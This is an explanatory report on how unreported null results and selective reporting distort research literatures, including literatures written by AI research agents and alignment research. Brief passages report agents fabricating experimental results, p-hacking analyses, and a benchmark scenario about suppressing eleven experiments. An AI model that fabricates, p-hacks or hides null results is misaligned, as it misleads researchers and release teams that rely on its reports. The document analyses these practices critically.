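# How unreported null results lower the reliability of a rapidly growing, AI-generated research literature

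## Null results, selective reporting and automated research

Suppose ten AI agents separately test the same new method for training a language model not to flatter its users. Nine of them find no benefit over the untrained model and move on to other ideas without writing anything up. The tenth finds a benefit and writes a report. Someone who reads that report learns about one successful experiment and has no way to learn about the other nine.

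The nine unreported results matter because one success in ten attempts is weak evidence. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test of a worthless method still shows a benefit about one time in twenty. Ten independent tests of such a method have about a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent success (calculated for this invented case as 1 − 0.95¹⁰). The tenth agent's report may therefore be accurate and still mislead readers who don't know about the other nine attempts.

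The nine unreported experiments are null results, and the choice to write up only the tenth is selective reporting. Statisticians have worried about the same habit in human researchers since at least the 1950s, and researchers in meta-science, the study of how research works, have modeled the damage it does. They built those models when an experiment usually took a person weeks or months. An AI agent can finish some kinds of experiment in an hour or two, so there may now be many more unreported attempts for each reported finding.

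### What a null result is, and what can cause one

An experiment produces a null result when it does not show the effect its designers set out to detect. A positive finding is a result that researchers report as showing the effect, usually because it passed a significance threshold or beat a baseline. A null result need not be exactly zero. Michelson and Morley measured a small drift when they looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. The drift was far too small to fit the theory, and their null result later contributed to the development of special relativity.

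Very different tests can produce the same log entry, "no significant difference." One of the nine agents that saw no benefit may have trained the model several times, scored it on thousands of prompts, and found no change in the rate of flattery. That is a well-run test, and it is evidence that any benefit is probably small. The agent may instead have trained the model once and scored it on forty prompts, in which case it could not have distinguished a real improvement of a few percentage points from noise. Or a bug may have loaded the untrained model twice, so that the agent compared the model with itself and never tested the method.

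The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn note that null results have many possible causes, so a failed replication is never quite conclusive. Ordinary significance tests do not help to separate these causes. Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it.

Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, re-examined 15 null effects from a large project that repeated published cancer experiments. The project had counted 11 of the 15 as successfully replicated because neither the original study nor the repeat reached significance. Pawel and colleagues applied a stricter test by checking whether the data ruled out every effect above a stated size. Even with a generous size, only 4 of the 15 pairs passed. The other 11 were inconclusive because the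 studies were too small to show whether the effect was there.

Broken runs are a particular worry with AI agents. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrong numbers in papers that agents wrote, cites a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure covers successes as well as failures, so it does not show what share of null results are caused by bugs. But with a rate that high, it is unwise to count an agent's null result against a method before checking that the experiment ran correctly.

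### Thresholds, power and priors

Most experimental fields use a significance threshold to decide what counts as a positive finding. Researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the method being tested had no effect. They call the result significant if the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 0.05.

The false positive rate is the probability that a test reports an effect when there is none. With a threshold of 0.05 it is nominally 5%, but in practice it is often higher. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. It rises with both sample size and effect size, so a claim about power means little without the assumed effect size. The prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. It is higher in fields where researchers test only their most promising ideas than in fields where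 they try everything.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory tests 100 training methods, 10 of which reduce flattery, so the prior is 10%. Each test has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The tests detect 8 of the 10 methods that work, and 4 or 5 of the 90 that do not work pass by chance. About a third of the 12 or 13 positive findings are therefore false. The other 87 or 88 results are null, including 2 for methods that work. If the tests had only 20% power, 8 of the 10 working methods would produce null results.

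If the laboratory publishes only its dozen positive findings, eight of them are still true, but readers cannot judge how many to doubt because they cannot tell whether the dozen came from 100 attempts or 15. The problem is worse when several groups test the same method, as with the ten agents, because the unreported null results then bear directly on the published claim.

Many machine learning reports show only that a new method beat a baseline score, with no p-value. Such a comparison still has a false positive rate, but nobody has stated it.

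### Where the ideas came from

In 1959, the statistician Theodore Sterling explained in *Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences* that if journals do not publish non-significant results, other investigators may unknowingly repeat the same experiment independently until one of them gets a significant result by chance and publishes it. Twenty years later, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. The file drawer is the stock of completed but unreported studies, most of them with null results. In the extreme case Rosenthal described, journals publish only the 5% of studies that came out positive by chance, and the other 95% go unreported. He also calculated how many unreported null results there could be before a published conclusion no longer held.

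Selective reporting, the wider term, means choosing what to report based on the results. It can hide a whole study or one experiment among several in a paper. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for AI systems doing research, includes a case in which the system plays the first author of a paper whose supervisor wants to report one significant experiment, with a p-value of 0.031, and suppress eleven others. If none of the twelve effects were real, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 46%, assuming independent tests. The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0042 here, so the 0.031 result is no longer significant. Readers can apply this correction only if they know there were twelve experiments.

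The second idea concerns choices inside a single experiment. One dataset can be analysed in many defensible ways, called forking paths, and a report usually shows only one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed by simulation that four ordinary kinds of flexibility, such as choosing when to stop collecting data or which outcome to report, can together raise a nominal 5% false positive rate to 61%. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, added that a researcher who runs only one analysis has the same problem if different data would have led them to choose a different one. Such a researcher may sincerely deny having searched for a significant result.

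The third idea is the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of positive findings that are true (about 64% in the laboratory example above). In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) calculated it from the prior, power and false positive rate, and treated selective reporting as a form of bias that lowers it. He also argued that PPV tends to fall as more teams study the same question, if readers pay attention to isolated successes, as in the example of the ten agents but with human teams. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply with the same title, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suppose, but objected that the supposed proof that most published findings are false was partly circular.

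### What an AI research agent does

An AI research agent is a language-model system that plans, codes, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems in computing, also counts systems that handle only one stage of research, provided that the system, not a person, picks the next action within that stage. The stages are generating an idea, reading the literature, designing and running experiments, analysing the results and drafting a manuscript. Some systems also review the manuscript.

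The ambition to automate research is older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace it to the "Robot Scientist" programme in yeast genetics two decades ago. Its machines logged their hypotheses and the origin of each result in a form other software could read, so anyone auditing a claim could look up what the machine had tried.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe a recent system that works on one fault at a time in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering agreement). Four agents first survey the literature, and then five others work in parallel. Each of the five reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes a short paper, without results, about its first choice. The system freezes that paper before anyone has seen a score, so the agent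 cannot change the rationale to suit the outcome. Language-model monitors check the code against the paper and the rules. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, a separate program scores it, and the score goes to a forum that the other agents can read. The agent repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours. Each agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that the experimenters paid human researchers for ideas.

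The agents can see one another's failed attempts, and the published charts plot every proposed method in order. However, the headline comparison with human ideas uses the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting score is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". The highest of many imprecise measurements is high partly by luck. To guard against this in their test of wider generalisation, they chose among the leading methods with one benchmark and then judged the winner with an automated audit that had played no part in the choice. The winner still beat the untrained model on almost every fault.

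Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues classified, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Released code lets a reader see how an experiment works, but not how many times the agent ran it before writing the manuscript.

Readers also cannot assume either that agents behave like the tenth one in the opening example or that they don't. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people asked had expected p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant) or cherry-picking. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found agents that refused to select results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. Even an agent that reports its null results faithfully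 does not help much if the person running it passes on only the successes.

### Automated alignment research and decisions to deploy

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. It is divided into research agendas, each with its own approach, which compete for people and compute. Two examples are interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. In automated alignment research, AI research agents do most of the work. The system that Chen and colleagues built is an early example.

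Alignment research affects deployment because developers cannot directly observe whether a model is safe to release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can measure the alignment of sufficiently advanced systems directly, so research has to target proxies. A decision to release such a model therefore relies on earlier research claims, for instance that a benchmark tracks the behaviour people care about, or that a training method improved the behaviour and not merely the score. Those claims are positive findings, and null results on the same questions may have gone unreported. If the nine null results on the anti-flattery method stay hidden, a release team may list the method as a working safeguard.

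The antidepressant reboxetine is a precedent from medicine, though a disputed one. Many European countries approved it on the strength of positive trials. A pooled analysis in 2010 concluded that the drug was ineffective and that the published record had been lopsided. Another in 2011 found flaws in that analysis and suggested that the drug does help in severe depression. Regulators had to decide whether to approve the drug long before this dispute.

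With AI, a finding may lead more directly to a decision, since the same company can run the agents, read their reports and release the model. The paper version of Chen and colleagues' work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), notes that the benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and that success on measurable faults may not carry over to open-ended research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expects the most trouble in open-ended research. It argues that on tasks without clear criteria, the outputs of both human and automated researchers, including safety assessments, will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. It expects the agents' errors to be harder to find, because training agents to win human approval leaves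 the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

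## How often a published positive finding is true

Someone deciding whether to rely on the anti-flattery method wants to know how likely it is that a reported success is real. The positive predictive value (PPV) is that probability for positive findings as a group. Unpublished null results affect it less often than people assume.

### Counting 1,000 hypotheses

Take the laboratory from the earlier example, with the same 10% prior, 80% power and 5% false positive rate, but let it test 1,000 training methods once each. (All counts for these 1,000 methods are arithmetic on assumed values, not measurements.)

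The tests detect 80 of the 100 working methods and miss 20. Of the 900 useless methods, 45 pass by chance and 855 come out null. The laboratory now has 125 positive findings, 80 of them true, so the PPV is 80/125, or 64%. The same steps give the general formula:

PPV = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all tests that are true positives, and the denominator adds the false positives.

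The PPV depends heavily on the prior. If only 1% of the methods worked, the tests would find 8 of them and pass about 50 useless ones, for a PPV of 14%. If half worked, the PPV would be 94%. Low power also reduces the PPV. With a 10% prior and 20% power, the laboratory still gets 45 false positives but finds only 20 working methods, so the PPV drops to 31%.

Ioannidis gave an extreme example from genetics. A team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and about ten are actually linked. With 60% power, the team finds six of the ten, along with roughly 5,000 false positives. A significant result raises the probability that a variant is linked about twelvefold, but only to 12 in 10,000.

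### Ioannidis's bias term

The calculation so far assumes that every test is run and reported honestly. Ioannidis added a term, u, for the share of results that should have been null but that researchers report as positive. The term covers poor design, manipulated analysis and distorted reporting. An AI agent that reruns a failed comparison with new random seeds until the method beats the baseline would increase u.

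He assumed that u is the same for true and false hypotheses, since researchers usually don't know which is which. With u at 0.3, the laboratory reports 6 of its 20 missed methods as successes, which doesn't lower the PPV. But it also reports about 257 of the 855 correct null results as successes. It now has roughly 388 positive findings, of which 86 are true, so the PPV is about 22%.

Better experiments can't fix this. If the laboratory had perfect tests, with 100% power and no chance errors, it would find all 100 working methods but still report 270 of the 900 useless ones as working, for a PPV of 27%. In a 2007 reply to critics, Ioannidis gave the general ceiling on PPV as 1 − u/(R + u), where u is the share of null results wrongly reported as positive and R is the prior expressed as odds (100 to 900 here, or 0.11). To get the PPV above 50%, researchers first have to bring u below R, which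 is about 11% in a field where one idea in ten works.

### One test or ten

Hiding null results affects the PPV differently from this bias. Suppose the laboratory reports its 125 positive findings honestly and deletes the other 875 results. The PPV is still 64%, because each method was tested only once and no deleted result bears on any published one.

The harm comes when several groups test the same claim. Let ten laboratories each test all 1,000 methods independently, without sharing results, and suppose that outsiders learn only which methods have succeeded somewhere. As with the ten agents, a useless method has about a 40% chance of at least one success, so about 361 of the 900 succeed somewhere. Practically all of the 100 working methods do too. Outsiders therefore hear of about 461 promising methods, of which 100 work, and the PPV is about 22%. Ioannidis's formula for n tests of equal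 power, written here with the prior as a probability, is:

PPV = prior × [1 − (1 − power)ⁿ] / {prior × [1 − (1 − power)ⁿ] + (1 − prior) × [1 − (1 − false positive rate)ⁿ]}

More hidden tests would push the figure lower still, towards the 10% prior.

A reader might instead see all ten results for one method, only one of them a success. A method that works should pass about eight of ten tests at 80% power, and would pass exactly one about four times in a million. A useless method would pass exactly one about 32% of the time. Starting from a 10% prior, this reader should put the chance that the method works at about one in 700,000. A reader who heard only that the method had succeeded at least once, and not about the nine null results, would put it at 22%.

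That conclusion depends on the null results coming from good tests. At 20% power, a working method would pass exactly one test in ten about 27% of the time, close to the 32% for a useless one. The reader's estimate would fall only from 10% to about 9%, because nine null results from forty-prompt experiments are weak evidence, published or not.

Ioannidis used this formula to argue that PPV falls as more teams join a field. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, called this a fallacy. They pointed out that the formula gives the probability that a claim is true when we know only that at least one of n studies was positive. This differs from the PPV of any one significant study taken alone, which stays the same however many other teams there are.

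The example of the ten laboratories shows why they are right. The laboratories run 10,000 tests in total and get 1,250 positive results, 800 for working methods and 450 for useless ones. If they publish every positive result, 64% of the published reports are true. But the true reports are concentrated on a few methods. Each working method has about eight positive reports, while a useless method with any positive reports has one or two. As a result, 22% of the methods with at least one positive report actually work.

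So the disagreement is largely about what to count, which depends on how researchers in a field behave. Ioannidis defended the result as a description of "furtive competing teams" that highlight their successes, and added that many teams with openly available results lead to genuine progress. In a 2014 interview, quoted in *PLOS interview with John Ioannidis*, he complained that people had misunderstood the point, which holds when scientists work in silos. Having many teams does damage only when people treat a first success as settling the question and nobody can see the failures.

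Repeated successes partly solve the problem even when all the null results stay unpublished. In the example, only about 10 useless methods pass three or more of their ten tests, so a method with at least three published successes has a 91% chance of working. This assumes that the tests are independent. If ten agents use the same buggy scoring script, they may all report success, and three reports then provide little more evidence than one.

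Genetics in the early 2000s gives an idea of how often such repeats succeed. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently. Low power and differences between study populations explain some of those failures, so the other 160 links were not all false.

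### Inflated effect sizes

Selective reporting also makes real effects look larger than they are. Suppose a method reduces flattery by 2 percentage points, and many agents test it in small experiments with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 2 points. To be significant at the usual threshold, an estimate has to be at least 3.9 points, about twice the standard error. An agent that correctly measures the effect as 2 points therefore gets a null result. Only agents whose chance errors exaggerate the effect enough to reach the threshold get a positive finding.

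About 17% of the tests pass, and their average estimate is 5 points, two and a half times the true effect. The average over all the tests, including null results, would be 2 points. (These figures and those below are calculated for this invented case, assuming normally distributed errors.) Readers will expect far too much of the method even if it works and every published report is honest and correctly analysed.

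*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) calls this a "winner's curse" that biases published estimates away from zero. The bias is much smaller in large experiments. With about eight times as much data, the standard error in the example falls to 0.7 points, about 82% of tests pass, and the average published effect is 2.2 points. The bias is severe when the true effect is very small. If the method reduced flattery by only 0.2 points, any significant benefit found in the original small experiments would be at least about twenty times too large.

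The exaggeration can then lead researchers to make the next experiment too small. A researcher who believes the 5-point figure might plan a follow-up with 80% power to detect an effect of that size, but it would have only about 20% power to detect the real 2-point effect. The follow-up would therefore be null about four times out of five, wrongly suggesting that the method doesn't work.

### Did Ioannidis prove his title?

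The formulas above are not in dispute. What critics rejected was the claim that they prove most published findings to be false.

Ioannidis's table of nine kinds of study shows the circularity objection most clearly. He assigned each kind a prior, a power and a value of u. Only two ended with a PPV above 50%, a large randomized trial and a pooled analysis of good trials, and they were also the only two to which he had given a prior of 50% or more. As Goodman and Greenland put it, the model made it virtually impossible for evidence from any study to overcome a low prior. Jonathan Wren's *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks* had made a simpler version of the complaint in 2005, when it argued that resting the argument on prior probabilities we cannot know begs the question.

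Goodman and Greenland then recalculated the table without the bias term, and two more kinds of study rose above 50%. Pooled analyses of small inconclusive trials reached 84%, and well-powered exploratory studies in epidemiology went from 20% to about 62%. The remaining five stayed below 50% because of low power or low priors. Ioannidis replied that even with no bias, the PPV is probably under 50% for most research outside large randomized trials. That may be true, but only if most research resembles those five rows, which the table can't show.

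Another objection is that the model treats p = 0.0001 and p = 0.04 alike, as passes. Goodman and Greenland measured the strength of a result by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the result is if the effect exists than if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the odds after the experiment. If we know only that a test with 80% power passed at 0.05, the factor is 16 (80% divided by 5%). A p-value of exactly 0.05 gives only 2.7, and a p-value of 0.001 gives 99. In the laboratory with the 10% prior, a finding at exactly 0.05 therefore has a 23% chance of being true, and one at 0.001 has a 92% chance. The PPV of 64% is an average over strong and weak findings.

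This correction doesn't consistently favour either side. It makes unlikely hypotheses more credible when the evidence for them is very strong. But Goodman and Greenland's factor for a p-value of exactly 0.01 is 15, so any result between 0.01 and 0.05 is weaker evidence than the model assumed. Ioannidis noted in his reply that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies fell in that range. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra*, found that, under assumptions he considered reasonable, someone who claims a discovery from a single p-value of 0.047 will be wrong at least 26% of the time.

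The bias term, u, drew the heaviest criticism, partly because it has so much influence. Setting u at 0.3 raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 34% and cuts the Bayes factor from 16 to 2.6. Even a u of 0.1, which Ioannidis assigned to good trials with little bias, cuts it to 5.7. Goodman and Greenland also thought that u lumped together practices that do different amounts of harm. They imagined a trial of a heart drug that shows no significant effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a strong one on heart function (p = 0.001). The investigators might report both results and emphasize the good one, leave out the result on deaths, or manipulate the data until the drug appears to save lives. Only manipulation creates false evidence. Leaving out the result on deaths withholds information readers need and distorts any later pooled estimate of mortality, but it doesn't make the finding about heart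 function less sound.

The critics seem to be right on this point, which matters particularly for null results. If an agent tests a method on twelve benchmarks and reports only the one where it helped, the bias term u models the problem poorly. The several-tests formula is a better model if all twelve benchmarks measure flattery. If they measure unrelated behaviours, the reported result may need no correction for bias at all, though someone who expected in advance that few of the twelve effects were real should start from a low prior. Goodman and Greenland warned against counting the same problem twice, once through a low prior and again through u.

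Ioannidis answered that many studies had found strong bias across research designs, and that researchers should understand and reduce it instead of ignoring it. That supports including some bias term, but it doesn't show that 0.3 is the right value for any particular field.

### Estimates from published p-values

Both sides had asked for more data, and Jager and Leek (2013) tried to supply some in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*. They wrote a program that collected 5,322 p-values by searching the abstracts of all 77,430 papers that five leading medical and epidemiology journals published between 2000 and 2010.

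Their method relies on true and false findings having different distributions of p-values. When there is no effect, a correctly calculated p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so false positives should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. When there is an effect, p-values cluster near zero. Jager and Leek fitted a mixture of the two distributions to the significant p-values and estimated from the evenly spread share that 14% of the reported discoveries were false. Estimates for individual journals ranged from 11% to 19%, and they found no significant trend over the decade.

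The two sides' estimates are similar for large randomized trials, since Ioannidis had put the PPV of a good one at 85%. They differ much more in epidemiology, where he had estimated that only one in five findings from a well-powered exploratory study would be true. Jager and Leek's estimate for the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, which publishes mainly observational research, was 89%. Some of that difference may come from Jager and Leek's use of abstracts, where authors tend to report their main results and leave out the speculative ones.

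The more serious weakness is that the method assumes every significant p-value had the same chance of being reported, which rules out the kind of selection at issue here. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Jager and Leek simulated researchers who run 20 tests and report only the smallest p-value. The method then underestimated the share of false findings, because the smallest of 20 chance p-values tends to lie near zero, as p-values from real effects do. They considered this an extreme scenario, and found that the error was smaller when the true share of false findings was low.

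These estimates are sensitive to which p-values are included and which results are assumed to reach publication. *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values* (Cao, Yi and Habiger, 2026) reports that one pair of discussants raised the 14% estimate to 20% just by including p-values of exactly 0.05. The paper also reanalyses the p-values from *The Lancet* under two assumptions about publication, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. It estimates that about 19% of the discoveries are false if all significant results are equally likely to be published, and about 30% if results with p-values below 0.025 are two and a half times as likely to be published as those between 0.025 and 0.05.

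They also list estimates from psychology. One, based on 35,515 papers, put the share of false discoveries at about 18%. Another, based on studies that other teams had repeated, put it at 48% or 35%, depending on the assumed spread of effect sizes. The higher figures are worth taking seriously because the repeats provide information that published p-values alone do not, but the repeats cover only 73 studies.

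None of these estimates exceeds 50%. In *Is most science false?* (2013), Leek concluded after the exchange that it was "pretty unlikely that most published research is false", and added that the answer probably varies with the field, the journal and the definitions of "false" and "most." Andrew Gelman objected to the definitions themselves, arguing in *Let’s stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017) that statistical claims are only loosely linked to scientific hypotheses. For example, hardly any change to a model's training has an effect of exactly zero, so the claim that the anti-flattery method "works" could be true even if the reduction is too small for any user to notice. Gelman considers inflated effect sizes a bigger problem than the number of false positives.

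### If the prior is unknown

Ioannidis acknowledged that any estimate of the prior would be considerably subjective. Much of the argument does not depend on one, because power, bias and hidden tests determine how much a positive finding changes the odds, whatever they were at the start. The table applies the formulas above to three possible priors, with a 5% false positive rate throughout.

| What the reader knows | Odds multiplied by | PPV if prior is 1% | PPV if prior is 10% | PPV if prior is 50% | Prior needed for PPV above 50% |
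|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test passed, 80% power | 16 | 14% | 64% | 94% | 6% |
| One test passed, 20% power | 4 | 4% | 31% | 80% | 20% |
| One test passed, 80% power, u = 0.3 | 2.6 | 3% | 22% | 72% | 28% |
| At least one of ten tests passed, 80% power | 2.5 | 2% | 22% | 71% | 29% |

The rows rank in the same order by strength of evidence for every prior. A reader who has no idea how many alignment methods work can still be confident that a success from one well-powered test is better evidence than a success that may have had nine hidden failures behind it. The inflation of effect sizes doesn't depend on the prior either, since the calculation never used one. Whether most published findings are false does depend on the prior, so that claim could be true in one field and false in another, and the formulas alone can't be used to determine which.

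Reported null results can also put a ceiling on the share of false findings without any assumption about the prior. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, used an insight of the statistician Sorić. For a given proportion of significant results, the share of false ones is highest if every real effect was detected, because any positives left over must then be chance. With a 5% false positive rate, this gives:

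maximum share false = (1 / proportion significant − 1) × 0.05 / 0.95

An earlier version of the argument, *Most published results in medical journals are not false* (2021), gives an example in which 30% of all tests are significant, so at most 12% of the significant findings are false. In the laboratory with 1,000 methods, 12.5% of the tests are significant, so at most 37% of the significant findings are false. This limit is just above the true figure of 36%, and a reader can calculate it without knowing that the prior was 10%.

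To use the formula, the reader needs at least a count of the 875 null results. With only the 125 successes, 100% of results appear significant and the formula gives a ceiling of zero. Schimmack and Bartoš therefore had to estimate the missing results with a statistical model of selection, which brings back some of the uncertainty in Jager and Leek's estimate.

Even a full count of tests is not enough to work out how many positive findings are false if the tests are biased. When u was 0.3, the laboratory reported about 388 positive findings from 1,000 tests. A reader who trusted the nominal 5% false positive rate would calculate that at most 8% of those findings were false, but 78% were.

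## How many null results go unreported, by people and by AI systems

Correcting for missing null results requires an estimate of how many are missing. The null reporting rate, the share of null results that become visible to other researchers, is hard to measure because a study that nobody wrote up usually leaves no record. The most reliable estimates come from archives and registries where researchers filed their plans before they had results, because others can look for the outcome of each planned study years later.

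### Survey experiments

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. From 2010 on, TESS accepted only about 23% of proposals. It also requires adequate statistical power, so its null results are more informative than those of a forty-prompt experiment.

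Franco and colleagues started from the 249 studies run between 2002 and 2012. They searched for manuscripts, published or not, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They excluded seven studies that had appeared in book chapters and 21 whose fate or result they couldn't establish, which left 221. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if all or most failed, and mixed otherwise. Of the 221 studies, 41% had strong results, 37% mixed and 22% null.

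About 60% of the strong results and half of the mixed ones reached print, compared with 20% of the null results. Most of the unpublished null results never got as far as a journal. Authors had not written a paper at all for 65% of the null studies, which is about four in five of those that stayed unpublished. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines, and Publication Patterns in Economics*, give percentages for the same studies at each stage, from which one can reconstruct approximate counts:

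| What happened to the study | Null results | Strong results |
|---|---|---|
| Authors never wrote it up | 31 | 4 |
| Authors wrote it up but did not publish it | 7 | 31 |
| Published | 10 | 56 |
| Total | 48 | 91 |

Among studies that researchers wrote up, null results were published almost as often as strong ones (10 of 17, compared with 56 of 87). Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between result and publication in this group. Journals may still be biased against null results, because 17 is a small sample and researchers may have written up only the null results they thought they could publish.

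Researchers' explanations suggest that they expected rejection. Franco and colleagues classified 26 detailed replies from researchers who had a null result and no paper. Fifteen had given up because they believed that null results have no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting. Nine had turned to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples. Readers of those two papers have no way to know that a larger experiment on a representative sample had produced a null result.

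The null reporting rate in TESS is 20% if only journal articles and books count as visible, and about 35% if any manuscript does. Both figures may be too high for social science in general, because TESS data take effort to obtain, which gives authors more reason than usual to publish whatever they find. Franco and colleagues also classified studies by how authors described their results. They did not reanalyse the data, partly because they could not tell which hypotheses predated the results, so some of the "strong" studies may have had null results until the author tried a different analysis.

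### Registered hypotheses in economics

Counting whole studies misses null results that authors drop from a paper before publication. The American Economic Association (AEA) keeps a registry where economists can list the hypotheses of a randomized trial in advance, so researchers can count unreported results by hypothesis instead. In the early phase of one project that did this, research assistants needed about 11 hours per study to list the registered hypotheses and search papers, appendices and policy reports for the results.

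That early phase covered 230 studies, and on average 58.4% of a study's hypotheses had no available result eight to nine years after registration. Forecasters had expected 76%. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to 317 studies with 5,048 hypotheses and found nearly the same average, 58%. Abandoned projects account for only part of the gap, since even studies that had produced a paper were missing results for about 48% of their hypotheses. In the early sample, about 31% of the hypotheses missing from such studies concerned a treatment group and an outcome that the paper did cover, but the authors hadn't reported the comparison they had registered.

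The search was also generous, counting results in any appendix and allowing changes to the hypothesis that the team considered consistent with the registration. Only about 20% of hypotheses had an unmodified result that was in the main text and not hard to find.

The 58% figure covers missing hypotheses of every kind, so it is not the share of null results that went missing, and nobody knows how most of the missing hypotheses turned out. Among the hypotheses that did have results, 64% were null, compared with under 10% of the published studies in TESS. The two projects count different things. An economics paper can lead with one strong effect and still report a dozen null comparisons in its tables, and the AEA project counts all of them. Null results made up 51% of results in the five most prestigious journals and 66% in other journals, although the top-five figure comes from only 31 studies.

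These numbers put a rough floor under the null reporting rate. If economists had tested every missing hypothesis and every one had come out null, about 32% of all null results would be visible. If the missing hypotheses had the same mix of results as the available ones, the rate would be 42%. (Both rates are illustrations calculated from the project's averages.)

To learn why results were missing, the team ran a randomized trial on the authors. One group received a blank form and an email encouraging them to report. Another received a form that the team had filled in with each registered hypothesis and the closest result it had found. A third received a completed form plus an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500. The team did not contact the fourth group, which served as a control.

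The email with a blank form had no detectable effect on how many results became available. The completed form raised the share by about 6 percentage points, and adding an offer of help did not raise it further. Researchers on six studies accepted research assistance, and no one pursued the offer of money. Lack of resources was evidently not the main obstacle for most of these researchers. Asking about a specific missing result prompted some of them to respond, but most of the missing results remained unavailable.

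About 68% of the recovered results were null, close to the share among results that were already available. This is some evidence that null results aren't the main reason economists drop registered hypotheses, but it isn't strong, because the recovered results came from only 27 studies whose authors chose to cooperate. Also, only a quarter of the recovered results had been unavailable before. About 56% had been public but so hard to find that the team missed them, and the team had seen the other 19% but judged them inconsistent with the registration.

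The authors also explained why 653 other hypotheses had no result. About half had no data, because the intervention had failed or never happened, or because nobody had collected the outcome. Another 20% had data that had not yet been analyzed, and the authors attributed 19% to low statistical power. An untested hypothesis has no null result to report, so the share of registered hypotheses with an unreported null result must be below 58%.

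### Estimates from published papers alone

Most fields have no archive like TESS, so researchers have to infer from published papers what is missing. Briggs and colleagues used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Among articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in the abstract, while over 90% highlighted significant ones. Their model of publication bias implies that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to be published, compared with about three times as likely in TESS.

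A different mix of results before publication can't easily explain the gap. If studies across political science came out null as often as those in TESS, the published record would look this lopsided only if a null result were at least 13 times less likely to be published than a significant one (calculated from the shares above). Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in results, since TESS studies are unusually well vetted. Part may also come from how abstracts present results. An author whose main hypothesis failed can lead with a significant subgroup, or change the analysis until the main result is significant. The article then counts as a positive finding, even though the study was published.

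Readers of published papers can't distinguish these possibilities. The difference matters for the PPV because Ioannidis's bias term u includes null results that authors turn into positive findings, but not those they leave unreported.

In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the study plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with 152 ordinary psychology papers, sampled by searching 633 journals for phrases about testing a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

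Suppose 44% of psychologists' hypotheses yield positive results before any selection. For selective publication alone to produce the 96%, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as null ones (again a calculation, not a measurement). That ratio is probably too high, because psychologists may choose the Registered Report format for hypotheses they already doubt, and because flexible analysis may have produced some of the extra positive results. Scheel and colleagues say only that reduced publication bias, less inflated false positive rates, or both are a plausible factor in the difference between the two percentages.

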